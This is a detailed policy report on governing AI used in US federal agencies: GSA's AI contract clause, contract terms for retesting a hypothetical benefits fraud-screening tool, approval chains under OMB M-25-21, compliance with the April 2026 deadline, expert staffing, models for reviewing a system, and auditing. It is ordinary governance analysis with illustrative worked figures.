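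*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if a large language model is a material feature and government data passes through it. The clause doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of such a model. It would also seem not to cover a fraud score produced without a large language model, so the invented agency would have to copy the terms into its own contract.

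The first draft of the clause applied to every AI system, so it would have covered the fraud score. GSA published it on 6 March, then extended the comment period to 3 April and dropped the clause from the contract update it was meant for (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). Contractors had objected to its broad scope and its ban on foreign AI, according to the law firm Jenner in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. A second draft, limited to large language models, followed on 17 June. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until 3 August, and GSA received more than 75 over the summer.

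The table compares the first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the final clause.

| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Any AI system | Products with a large language model as a material feature |
| Tools for running the government's tests | The contractor must provide them | The contractor makes best efforts to provide them |
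| Notice of a harmful change | Within 7 days of identifying it | The same |
| Access to a new model before the switch | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days, or 15 for minor versions | The same |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

Most of the argument was about data ownership, foreign suppliers and political neutrality, and the testing terms changed little. The right to suspend became stronger, but the duty to supply testing tools became weaker. This matters because a right to test is of little use if the agency cannot connect its tests to the product.

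PSC (2026), an association of companies that sell services to the government, also asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. A GSA spokesperson replied that the revisions would "reduce duplicative compliance burdens" and make the clause more workable commercially. Palantir, the data analytics company, had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

### Access to the running system

If the contract gives the buyer no right of access, the vendor can refuse a test or offer a demonstration copy that behaves better than the product. GSA's clause lets the government run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". It can use its own benchmarks to test the system in the form its staff use. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises buyers to try testing the system this way during a pilot, because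 a test of a separate copy would not show how the real service behaves.

The March draft also let the government keep its test questions secret by classifying its benchmarks, data and methods as government data that it did not have to disclose.

The agency should also agree on the price of testing in the contract. Tool A, which won the trial, costs $900,000 a year for 100,000 claims, or $9 a claim. If the vendor charged the same for test claims, rescoring last year's claims would cost as much as another year's licence, which would discourage the agency from doing it.

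Like M-25-21, GSA's clause doesn't specify a test method, a number of cases or a pass mark. Its list of things to test is also vague in places. McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said one item, "unsolicited ideological content", "could mean very different things to different people". McSherry wanted requirements that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public could understand, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

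Earlier drafts went further by requiring contractors to follow the "unbiased AI principles" of M-26-04. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) listed these principles among the main complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. GSA then removed most of the language. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective and to have it acknowledge uncertainty, though the government can still ask for documents about the principles. Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and considers the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also welcomed it, but thinks the new wording still leaves officials a little room to pressure a vendor.

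An open-ended list lets a benefits agency test for things that matter to claimants but that GSA didn't think of, such as wrongly stopped payments. But a vendor whose product fails on "truthfulness" can't tell whether the official measured it fairly or wanted a different vendor. Writing the measure and the limit into each contract would solve both problems. GSA can't do that for every product it buys, but an agency buying one fraud tool can.

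### Records and documents

If wrong flags rise in May, the agency needs a record of every claim's inputs, score, cut-off, time and version number to tell whether a new version or a new kind of claimant is responsible. It needs the same record to identify the families whose payments a faulty version stopped, and to give an auditor something to examine. In Barcelona, the auditors could find a gap between men and women but not its source, because nobody had recorded which search terms and filters the analysts used.

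For products that carry out several steps, the March draft required a summary of each stage, including a rationale whenever the system chose between models. The final clause requires a summary of the steps, model choices and sources that the system records, and a log of which people viewed the data. It also states, as Zava notes, that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This change is sensible because a model can produce a convincing rationale that had nothing to do with its answer. But a vendor whose system keeps few records will have little to provide. If a required capability is missing when the contract starts, the vendor can offer an interim substitute and make best efforts to develop the missing capability.

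The definition of government data could also cause trouble because it includes the system's output but excludes "technical system-level generated information", and a vendor might argue that a version number falls under the exclusion. The agency should list the fields it wants by name.

Vendors objected that documents about how their systems work would expose trade secrets. GSA responded in the June draft with an exception for trade secrets, according to the law firm Crowell in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The exception limits testing less than it appears to, because an agency that can run the tool can count how many honest claims it flags without seeing the source code. But the agency does need to keep the exception from covering error rates, since one city's vendor had already called basic performance figures "proprietary". A sentence in the contract stating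 that test results are never a trade secret would be enough.

### Notice of changes and time to retest

A vendor can make a tool worse without anyone at the agency touching it. Under GSA's clause, the contractor has to report a material change within seven calendar days of identifying it if the change materially does one of the following:

- increases bias in the output;
- weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints;
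- degrades its performance or truthfulness.

The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, so the government may hear about it long after the change. Suppose tool A, which wrongly flags about 29 honest claims a week, receives an update that doubles that number. If the vendor takes six weeks to notice and another week to report it, about 200 extra families will have had their payments stopped by then. A vendor that never checks its updates on benefit claims may never identify the problem, so the seven-day deadline may never start.

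Some damaging changes wouldn't count as a loss of performance. For example, an update might add ten points to every score. The claims would stay in the same order, so the vendor's accuracy tests would show no change, but far more claims would exceed the agency's cut-off. If the effect matched a move from the high cut-off to the low one in the earlier test, the number of honest claims held up would rise from 1,470 to 9,800 a year. The agency therefore needs notice before any change that can alter a score, whether or not the vendor thinks the change makes the system worse.

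Agencies need time to act on notice of a model change. When a contractor plans to discontinue or replace a model, GSA's clause requires it to make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. The March draft did not define "major" or "minor", so a contractor could choose whichever label suits it.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on how much the agency has prepared. Suppose tool A has run for a year and performed as the trial predicted. Investigators checked all 2,400 claims it flagged and found 900 frauds. The agency now runs the new version on the same year's claims and again takes the 2,400 with the highest scores. If the old version also flagged 2,000 of these, the agency has their outcomes on file and only has to check a sample of the other 400.

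Suppose investigators check 150 of the 400 claims that only the new version flags and find 30 frauds, which suggests about 80 in all. The 400 claims that the new version dropped contained 120 known frauds. The new version would find about 40 fewer frauds a year, give or take 20, and delay about 1,540 honest claims instead of 1,500. It would still meet the 2% limit, but the old version was better, and an agency with the right to refuse an update could keep it.

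Those 150 investigations would take the current staff about 18 days if they did nothing else. They couldn't finish within a 15-day window, and finishing within 30 days would take more than half their time. With 60 days, they could fit the retest around their normal work.

### The companies behind the vendor

Many vendors build on a model that another company makes and runs. If the contract binds only the vendor, an auditor who asks how the model changed may be told that only the model's supplier knows, and that supplier has no contractual obligation to the agency.

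GSA's June draft tried to solve this by extending duties through the whole supply chain, including to companies that had no part in the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). PSC called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download without signing a contract. Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, proposed a different principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

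GSA largely adopted Andrews's principle, so the contractor now has to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. This limits testing less than it might seem to. If a developer hands over a copy of its model and never sees the claims, it can't alter that copy afterwards, and the agency can go on testing it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can alter it at any time, but because it also handles the data, the contractor has to pass the clause on to it.

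The clause protects the agency least where it depends most on a supplier. When another company decides to retire a model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 models on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that used its full five business days would have left the agency about 54 days, and the contractor would have needed some of those to adapt its product to the new model. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which developers use to test models, to shut down on the same day as the Anthropic model. A customer who relied on both would have had to replace the model and the tool for testing it at the same time.

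Contractors show that they comply partly through attestations (signed statements) from their subcontractors and records of the checks they made when choosing them. An auditor can't test a model with a signed statement, so the fraud-screening agency should also reserve the right to send an auditor to any company that runs the model or stores the claims, with access to the version history and logs.

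GSA's treatment of open models mainly concerns foreign control. The final clause defines a fully open model as one whose design, parameters (the numbers learned in training), code and data are all public, while only the parameters of an open-weight model are public. Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to fully open models or other open-source components, but open-weight models are not exempt. Both kinds of model also make testing easier to sustain, because an agency can store its own copy and nobody can withdraw the version that passed.

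### Suspension and exit

Without a suspension term, an agency can still tell its staff to ignore a score, but it may be unable to stop the service without breaching the contract. Both earlier drafts let the government suspend a product until the contractor had dealt with the problem, which invites a dispute over whether there is a problem. The final clause lets the government suspend "at any time", so it can protect people before it has collected proof. For the fraud tool, that might prevent a month of wrongly stopped payments.

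The March draft did not address fees during a suspension. Tool A costs $75,000 a month, and a manager who would still have to pay for it during a suspension will be tempted to keep using it. The contract should stop the fee when a suspension is due to a fault in the vendor's product. The agency also needs enough trained investigators to choose claims without the tool, or it will hesitate to suspend it even when the contract clearly gives it the right to.

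If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor owes decommissioning costs up to 25% of the affected order. On a one-year order for tool A, that is at most $225,000. The March draft had no cap, but it made the contractor liable only for breaking the "unbiased AI principles", so the agency could have recovered nothing under that paragraph for a tool that flagged too many honest people. A cap is reasonable because small vendors might not bid if one failed order could ruin them. Decommissioning means switching a product off and moving the work elsewhere. The agency shouldn't assume that it includes reopening thousands of claims, and should negotiate a separate term for that.

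When a contract ends, the agency needs its data in a form that another vendor's software can read. Otherwise it can't test a replacement fairly, and leaving the old vendor becomes hard. The March draft required export in open formats, with the links between records intact.

The final clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and to document the deletion. This protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If the vendor had fine-tuned its model on the agency's claims and then deleted that version, nobody could rerun it for a claimant who appeals a year later. The clause lets the government direct otherwise in writing. The agency should use that power to keep a working copy, or have an independent office keep one, until the last deadline for appeals has passed.

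### A change-and-retest term for the fraud tool

A vendor will object to freezing its product, with some justification, because it has to repair security holes quickly and running two versions side by side costs money. The term below allows urgent repairs that do not change the scores, and it limits how long both versions run by giving the agency a deadline as well. The practice file is the set of 5,000 old claims that every finalist received before the trial.

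1. The vendor will not change the model, its settings, its data sources or its scoring scale without the agency's written approval. It may make an urgent security repair at once if every claim in the practice file still gets the same score, and will tell the agency within one working day.
2. The vendor will deliver each new version, with a description of what changed, at least 60 days before the proposed switch. The agency will decide within those 60 days, and the old version will keep running until it does.
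3. The agency will run both versions on the past year's claims, on computers that the vendor cannot reach and at no extra charge. Investigators will check at least 150 of the claims that only the new version flags, or all of them if there are fewer.
4. The new version passes if it wrongly flags no more than 2% of honest claims, overall and in each main group of claimants named in the contract. The upper end of the margin of error must meet this limit. The agency may still refuse a version that finds less fraud than the old one.
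5. If the new version fails, the vendor may correct it and try again on claims that the agency did not use in the failed test. The agency will publish the number of attempts.
6. If another company plans to withdraw a model that the tool needs, the vendor will forward the notice within two working days. If no replacement has passed by the withdrawal date, the agency will stop using the tool and its investigators will choose claims themselves.
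7. The agency may suspend the tool at any time. It will pay no fee for any period in which a failed test, an unapproved change or a withdrawn model keeps the tool out of use.
8. The vendor will put matching duties into its contract with every company that runs the model or handles the claims, and will let the agency's auditor inspect their records.

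## Who approves a system, and with what expertise

The fraud-screening agency now has trial results for tool A and a contract that lets it retest, but someone still has to decide whether the tool may stop people's payments. Vought divides that decision among several officials and allows the person who most wants the tool to be the one who signs.

### The approval chain under M-25-21

Every agency has a chief AI officer, who may already run its technology or data but must have "significant expertise in AI". The officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, arranges the independent reviews, oversees compliance and keeps the inventory. The officer must also promote AI adoption, the first duty on the memo's list. If the chief information officer also holds this job, the same person may buy a tool and check its compliance.

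Large departments must also have an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or someone of similar rank. Its members must cover IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, and civil rights and liberties. These are the right people to ask about a fraud screen, but the memo doesn't require the board to look at or vote on any particular system.

The memo sets no qualifications for the independent reviewer who comments on the impact assessment, so the reviewer could be a statistician, or a manager from another office who has never read a test report.

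Finally, an official signs the risk acceptance. Vought tells agencies to give this power to "trained and accountable" officials "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably people who answer for the programme's results. For tool A, that probably means the head of the fraud programme, who understands the work and can act quickly if something goes wrong. But the agency will judge that person mainly on how much fraud the programme finds, while the appeals office records payments stopped by mistake, and only if the families appeal. Canada's directive partly avoids this problem by having more senior officials approve riskier systems.

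Tool A also needs a separate security approval. An older OMB circular requires an official to authorise a federal information system before it operates, and Vought states that accepting an AI tool's risks does not replace this authorisation. The security official checks whether an intruder could read the claims or change the scores, so a tool that flags the wrong people can still pass.

### Waivers and the duty to stop

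The chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular use on either of two grounds: that following the practice would, on balance, put people's safety or rights in more danger, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must base the waiver on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

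The first ground makes sense in an emergency. After a hurricane, an agency might have a tool that finds flooded homes in aerial photographs, and two months of testing could delay help to families. The second is easier to apply too broadly, because the memo defines neither "unacceptable" nor "critical". A benefits office with a long backlog could describe almost any test as an impediment, and its chief AI officer could renew the waiver every year. A practice guide could require each waiver to name a substitute safeguard and a date by which the agency will meet the original requirement.

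An agency that has neither followed the practices nor obtained a waiver must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". An agency must also stop using high-impact AI if it cannot properly mitigate the risk.

The memo doesn't specify who must switch the tool off and sets no penalty for leaving it on. OMB can ask for compliance records. Claimants probably can't enforce the duty in court, because the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

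### What the approvers need to know

A sound approval of tool A draws on five kinds of knowledge, and nobody is likely to have them all.

| Knowledge | A question it answers | Who often lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Does a measured rate of 1.5% show that the true rate is below 2%? | Programme managers, lawyers, purchasing staff |
| Security | Could an outsider read the claims or change a score? | Programme managers, statisticians |
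| Law | May the agency stop a payment before it has proved anything? | Data scientists, vendors |
| The programme | How long does it take to restart a payment? | Vendors, outside experts |
| Life as a claimant | What does a family do for six weeks without money? | Most people in the approval chain |

Canada's experience suggests that technical staff shouldn't carry out impact assessments alone. IT departments often ran the early ones there. Deshaies, whom World Privacy Forum interviewed, suggested that computer scientists without a background in law or social impacts may be ill-equipped to do them. Hall, another interviewee, said a more mixed team had improved the assessments at the immigration department, which accounts for nearly half of those Canada has published.

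Someone who understands statistics also has to review the test results before anyone approves the system. A lawyer can confirm that the agency may investigate flagged claims without noticing that the vendor measured precision on a sample in which half the cases were fraudulent, and programme staff may not notice either.

The governance board has no seat reserved for claimants. The memo recommends consulting the public through hearings, surveys and usability tests, but it doesn't require anyone to show the results to the official who accepts the risk. Even when people with the right knowledge take part, officials can ignore them. Government lawyers warned about Robodebt before it began, and Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients called for an end to Smart Check more than a year before the city dropped it. An approval process therefore has to require officials both to invite experts and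 to answer their objections.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to document that their high-impact uses followed the seven practices. After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Labor said that it had put every practice in place and had paused or ended any use that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, software that removes personal details. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, where the requirements don't apply.

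Some agencies' answers didn't match their records. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The State Department had entered nothing about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services did not reply or post an updated inventory. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse because "people knew this deadline was coming up".

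The Environmental Protection Agency took the high-impact label off a records system that was already in use, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products already in use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Copilot is a general assistant, and no single label really suits both tidying up meeting notes and deciding which job applicants to reject.

Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the department classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. Perhaps the classification changed after the officer signed the waiver.

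The best-known figure on compliance comes from Brookings, which found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. Brookings counted a use if any of this information was missing, even if the tool had been thoroughly tested and lacked only an entry on appeals, so the figure doesn't show how many tools went untested. Agencies also compiled those inventories before the April deadline, and an agency can run a good test and forget to report it. Transportation was one of the departments with no update, even though it has a standing committee on rights and safety.

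A completed form can make testing look more thorough than it was. VA's entries show that someone answered nine questions about each of 90 tools, but a reader can't tell from a "yes" under pre-deployment testing how many cases staff tried.

OMB could find out whether high-impact uses were tested by asking for the test files behind 30 deployed ones, chosen at random. If agencies produced all 30, OMB could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about one in ten uses lacked a test. If six were missing, it would know that the problem goes well beyond paperwork. It could also publish the best of the other 24 as models for other agencies.

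### Too few people to review the tools

Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which just over 1,600 (just under 3%) mentioned AI. The yearly number rose from none in 2016 to 318 in 2024, after the Biden administration began a hiring drive. From the start of 2025 until Brookings reported in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about half the 2024 figure over a longer period, though the two counts may not use exactly the same definition.

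Job listings are a rough measure of expertise. One listing can fill several posts, and a statistician with long experience of checking survey samples could judge the fraud-screen test very well without having held an "AI" job. Listings also don't record departures. At least a quarter of the AI listings date from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired through them would still have been on probation, and easiest to dismiss, when the government cut its workforce in early 2025. Brookings could not establish how many of them left.

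The shortage matters more because contractors do so much of the work. They helped build 72% of the deployed uses whose developers are known, and the agency's own experts are often the only people involved who have no stake in the sale.

According to GAO, VA has reported difficulty hiring and developing an AI workforce and complying with federal policy. Those difficulties are a good reason to check some of its 90 completed entries, though they don't show that the entries are wrong.

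### Vacant posts at the Defense Department

Oversight that exists mainly on paper can be moved down the hierarchy, as happened at the Pentagon. M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems, for which the Defense Department has its own "Responsible AI" programme. GAO explained in October 2026 that a central office led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. That office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it was moved one level down, to the under secretary for research and engineering.

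In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for the central responsible-AI team, including an AI ethicist. In February 2026 only three were filled, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the GAO report. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council has resumed, but it has no charter defining its role or how often it meets. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

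GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and that four said their offices had not identified operational risks. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. The Marine Corps could not use the responsible-AI tools on classified networks.

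Ten cases can't represent the 378 the department had counted by February 2026. Despite the vacancies, the services have their own staff to test military AI, and nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the council's long break they had run into problems that working together would have helped with. Air Force officials trying to build their own oversight structure, for instance, struggled to find out how others did it.

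The department agreed by email to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but gave no completion date. GAO had earlier recommended that the department set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in May 2026.

### Five ways to organise an approval

An agency short of experts can look for them elsewhere. The main options differ in who picks the examiner and who can say no.

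| Model | Example | Who picks the examiner | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-agency review | Small Business Administration | The agency | The official who accepts the risk, or the chief AI officer |
| Peer review | Canadian visa triage | The department | The official or board that approves the system |
| Central test team | GSA's tests for USAi | GSA | GSA, on its own platform only |
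| Accredited assessors | FedRAMP, for cloud security | The vendor, from an approved list | The government officials who authorise the service |
| Prior licence | Medical devices | The regulator | The regulator |

**In-agency review** is quick and cheap, and the reviewers know the programme or can easily ask colleagues who do, but it fails if the agency doesn't carry it out. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that the agency had not convened its AI governance board or set up a process to identify high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The agency was also piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had left it out of its inventory. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed,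 with good reason, because fraud detection is on Vought's list. The SBA accepted all six recommendations, but only after someone outside its management had raised the issue.

Even diligent offices can disagree about which uses of AI are high-impact. Brookings found that, within the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency removed the high-impact label whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while the border agency kept the label on uses where the output was not the sole basis.

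**Peer review** brings in people who don't work on the project. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks for reviewers with at least five years' relevant experience, or a suitable mix of education and work, and covers both technical and ethical expertise. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers first check the answers in the impact assessment against the evidence. If they don't match, the reviewers should pause until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before it launches the system. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the immigration department's system for sorting overseas visitor visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of that system, lists the review among its sources, so outsiders do use these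 documents.

The weak point is that the department chooses the reviewer, may pay them, and receives the report. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and suggests paying the reviewer's institution instead. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers don't have to rerun the tests, so they could miss a bad sample if the report is well written. They report to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, who can launch the system despite their findings if it is at one of the two lower levels.

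Setting up such a scheme also takes time. The Canadian government had no experience of these reviews when it issued its directive in 2019, and two professors, Millar and Bronson, helped it work out how to do them, according to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*. For a while the directive did not require departments to publish anything about a review or tell them when to hold one, the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found. The guide did not come out until January 2025.

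**A central test team** makes the best use of scarce statisticians. If each review took one specialist a month, about 37 full-time specialists could review all 445 high-impact federal uses once a year. If each review also took a lawyer a month, the team would need about 74 people. That is a small team for a government of this size, but the people would be hard to find. GSA already does something similar on a small scale when it tests products for its shared chatbot platform, a practice described in GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*.

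GSA's reliability tests can't show whether a chatbot gives correct answers about one agency's benefit rules. A central team that tests products in its own laboratory knows too little about the programmes that will use them, and one that tries to learn every programme will soon have a backlog of reviews. GSA also wants agencies to use its platform, which gives it a mild conflict of interest.

**Accredited assessors** are private firms that a government or accreditation body has judged competent. FedRAMP, the US scheme for authorising cloud services, has long relied on them to check security controls. The supply of assessors can grow with demand, and they learn where the weak spots usually are because they see many vendors. But the vendor normally chooses and pays the assessor. Europe uses a similar arrangement for medical devices, and it failed when the French company Poly Implant Prothèse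 filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that the company paid to certify its quality system, did not discover this. Accreditation for AI also requires a standard to assess systems against, and no general standard specifies how many honest claimants a fraud tool may flag.

**A prior licence** is the only model that bars a system from use until it is approved. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Before it could sell the system, the company had to produce evidence that it worked, and it ran a test on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The targets, fixed beforehand, were a miss rate below 15% and a false positive rate below 17.5%, and the system achieved about 13% and 9%. A practice guide should ask for very similar evidence for the fraud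 screen.

Licensing also allows shortcuts, however. The FDA clears most devices that need its review because they resemble one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. It cleared DePuy's metal hip this way, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. Licensing also suits products that many buyers use in the same way, so a licence for vendors' products would not have covered Robodebt, which a government department designed for itself. Congress would also have to create the licence, since OMB can't do so by memo.

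For the fraud screen, a central team is the most useful addition to in-agency review. The agency knows its claims and has investigators who can establish whether a claim is fraudulent. It may lack someone who can tell whether 100 investigations are enough to test the screen, but it could borrow such a person from the central team for a few weeks. A licence would be justified for a product that hundreds of offices use for the same decision, such as a facial recognition system for checking identity.

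### Reusing another agency's approval

When one agency has approved a tool, the next will ask why it has to start again. To reduce this repetition, Vought tells agencies in his memo to reuse "assessments of AI performance" and to streamline approvals for uses that are closely related and carry similar risks.

FedRAMP is a precedent. Before the government started it in 2011, each agency checked a cloud service's security for itself. Under FedRAMP, agencies can all use the same package of evidence, and a 2022 law requires them to presume that the package is adequate. Each agency still signs its own authorisation. Sharing evidence works because most of what the assessors check, such as how the company encrypts data and who can enter its data centres, is the same for every customer.

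FedRAMP has a reputation for being slow. Brookings reports that commenters told the White House science office that the scheme relied on a single large package of documents at the start, which fits badly with software that changes every few weeks. A reform called FedRAMP 20x aims to speed up the process and remove the need for an agency sponsor. An approval system for AI that copied the old process would produce a large file on a version no longer in use.

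An AI tool's error rates depend partly on the people it judges. Suppose a second agency also receives 100,000 claims a year, but only 0.5% are fraudulent, compared with 2% at the first agency. Assume tool A performs there as it did in the first agency's trial, with a miss rate of 55% and a false positive rate of about 1.5%.

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 500 |
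| Frauds found | 900 | 225 |
| Honest claims held up | 1,500 | about 1,520 |
| Precision | 38% | 13% |

The tool still meets the 2% limit, so a reviewer who looked only at that figure would approve it. But the second agency would investigate about 1,750 people to find 225 frauds, and about seven in eight of those investigated would be honest. Its investigators might do better without the tool. In practice the error rates would change too, because a pattern that suggests fraud in unemployment claims may be normal in farm subsidy claims.

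A system's use can change even if the claimants stay the same. Testing that is good enough for Britain's advances model, which usually causes a one-day delay, is far from enough to justify a fraud penalty like those Michigan imposed. Vought's definition of a significant modification includes a significant change in the context, scope or purpose of a use, so an agency that approves a tool for choosing which claimants to telephone needs to reassess it before using it to stop payments.

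The second agency can still save a lot of work. It can take over the security package, the vendor's documents, the test plan and the contract terms, and it can use the first agency's results to decide whether the tool is worth trying. It has to do four things itself:

- investigate about 100 of its own flagged claims;
- confirm that its own law allows the action that follows a flag;
- measure how many mistakes its own reviewers catch, if it relies on them;
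- have its own official accept the risk.

The first of these would find about 13 frauds, compared with the 38 suggested by the first agency's results. That difference is enough to stop the purchase, or at least to prompt debate about it.

### What the official should sign

For the fraud screen, a practice guide could have the agency's deputy head, rather than the fraud programme, decide whether to accept the risk. The programme's manager would still write the case for the tool. Before the deputy head signs, a statistician, a security official, a lawyer, someone who runs the payments and a representative of claimants would each give a signed answer to the question in their own field. If the deputy head overrules one of them, the agency would publish the objection and the reason for overruling it.

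If the post responsible for an answer is vacant, that answer should count as missing. An agency with no statistician, for example, would have to delay the launch until it could borrow one from another agency or a central team. This would be inconvenient, but it would give senior officials a reason to fill the post. The Pentagon's managers seem not to have had such a reason.

The approval could fit on one page and would expire after a year. It would name the version of tool A, the cut-off score, the claims the tool may score, what happens to a flagged claim and the number of investigations the agency can staff. If the agency changed any of these before the year was up, for example by stopping payments for a new type of benefit, it would need a new signature.

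## Auditing and monitoring systems in use

Tool A begins stopping payments once the deputy head signs the approval, which lasts a year. During that year, the agency's own staff need to keep measuring how often the tool is wrong. Audits are less frequent but can cover things the staff have stopped noticing. M-25-21 requires monitoring but not an outside audit.

### An audit of the fraud screen

An audit of tool A could go through these steps:

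1. The auditor chooses the criteria, which are the standards for judging the tool. They might include the 2% limit, the ten-day deadline for restarting a wrongly stopped payment, and the terms of the signed approval.
2. The auditor sets the scope, here one year of claims, from the first score to the last appeal.
3. The auditor requests access to the claims, scores, logs and version history, a working copy of the tool, and the staff who use it.
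4. The auditor gathers evidence, for example by drawing 200 wrongly flagged claims at random and checking when each payment restarted.
5. The auditor writes the findings, each with a criterion, a result and a cause. In 60 of the 200 files, say, the payment took more than ten days to restart, because only one clerk could restart it. The agency replies in writing.
6. The auditor publishes the findings and the reply, without personal data or details that would help a fraudster.
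7. A year later, the auditor returns to see whether a second clerk can restart payments.

Auditors can easily skip the last step, checking whether their recommendations were carried out, because by then they have other work. New York's state comptroller, DiNapoli, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI in New York City's agencies in 2023 and later followed up. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city still had no complete list of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. Without a complete list, an auditor can't consider every system when choosing which to examine.

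### What each level of access reveals

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes audits and other assessments in Latin America and India in which investigators' access varied widely.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Inputs, purpose and flaws in the design | Error rates and actual use | A university team reconstructed an Argentine system for predicting teenage pregnancy and found contamination in its training data |
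| Queries to the system | Errors on cases the auditor supplies | Training data, and what officials do with the output | Researchers found that commercial face-recognition services did much worse on Indian faces |
| Records of use | Whom officials checked and what happened next | Why the model gave a particular score | Court-ordered experts found that Buenos Aires had searched for people it had no right to search for |
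| Model and training data | What the model learned, and from whom | What officials do with the output | Auditors found that a child-welfare model mainly detected poverty |

The Buenos Aires case shows why auditors need access to more than the model. The law allowed the city to use its facial recognition system only to look for fugitives on an official list. The experts found that the city had run queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on that list, and a court declared the system unconstitutional. Testers could have measured the accuracy of the face matching without discovering these queries.

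An auditor who could query tool A and read the records of its use would learn most of what matters to claimants. Access to the model would help the auditor explain problems, such as why the tool flags shelter residents. The records have to contain the right fields, though. The Barcelona auditors looked for the analysts' search terms and found that the records did not include them.

### Who does the auditing

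| Auditor | Independence | Access | Power to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit or inspector general | Works inside the agency, though an inspector general has more protection from its managers | Usually the widest | Can take findings to the agency's leaders |
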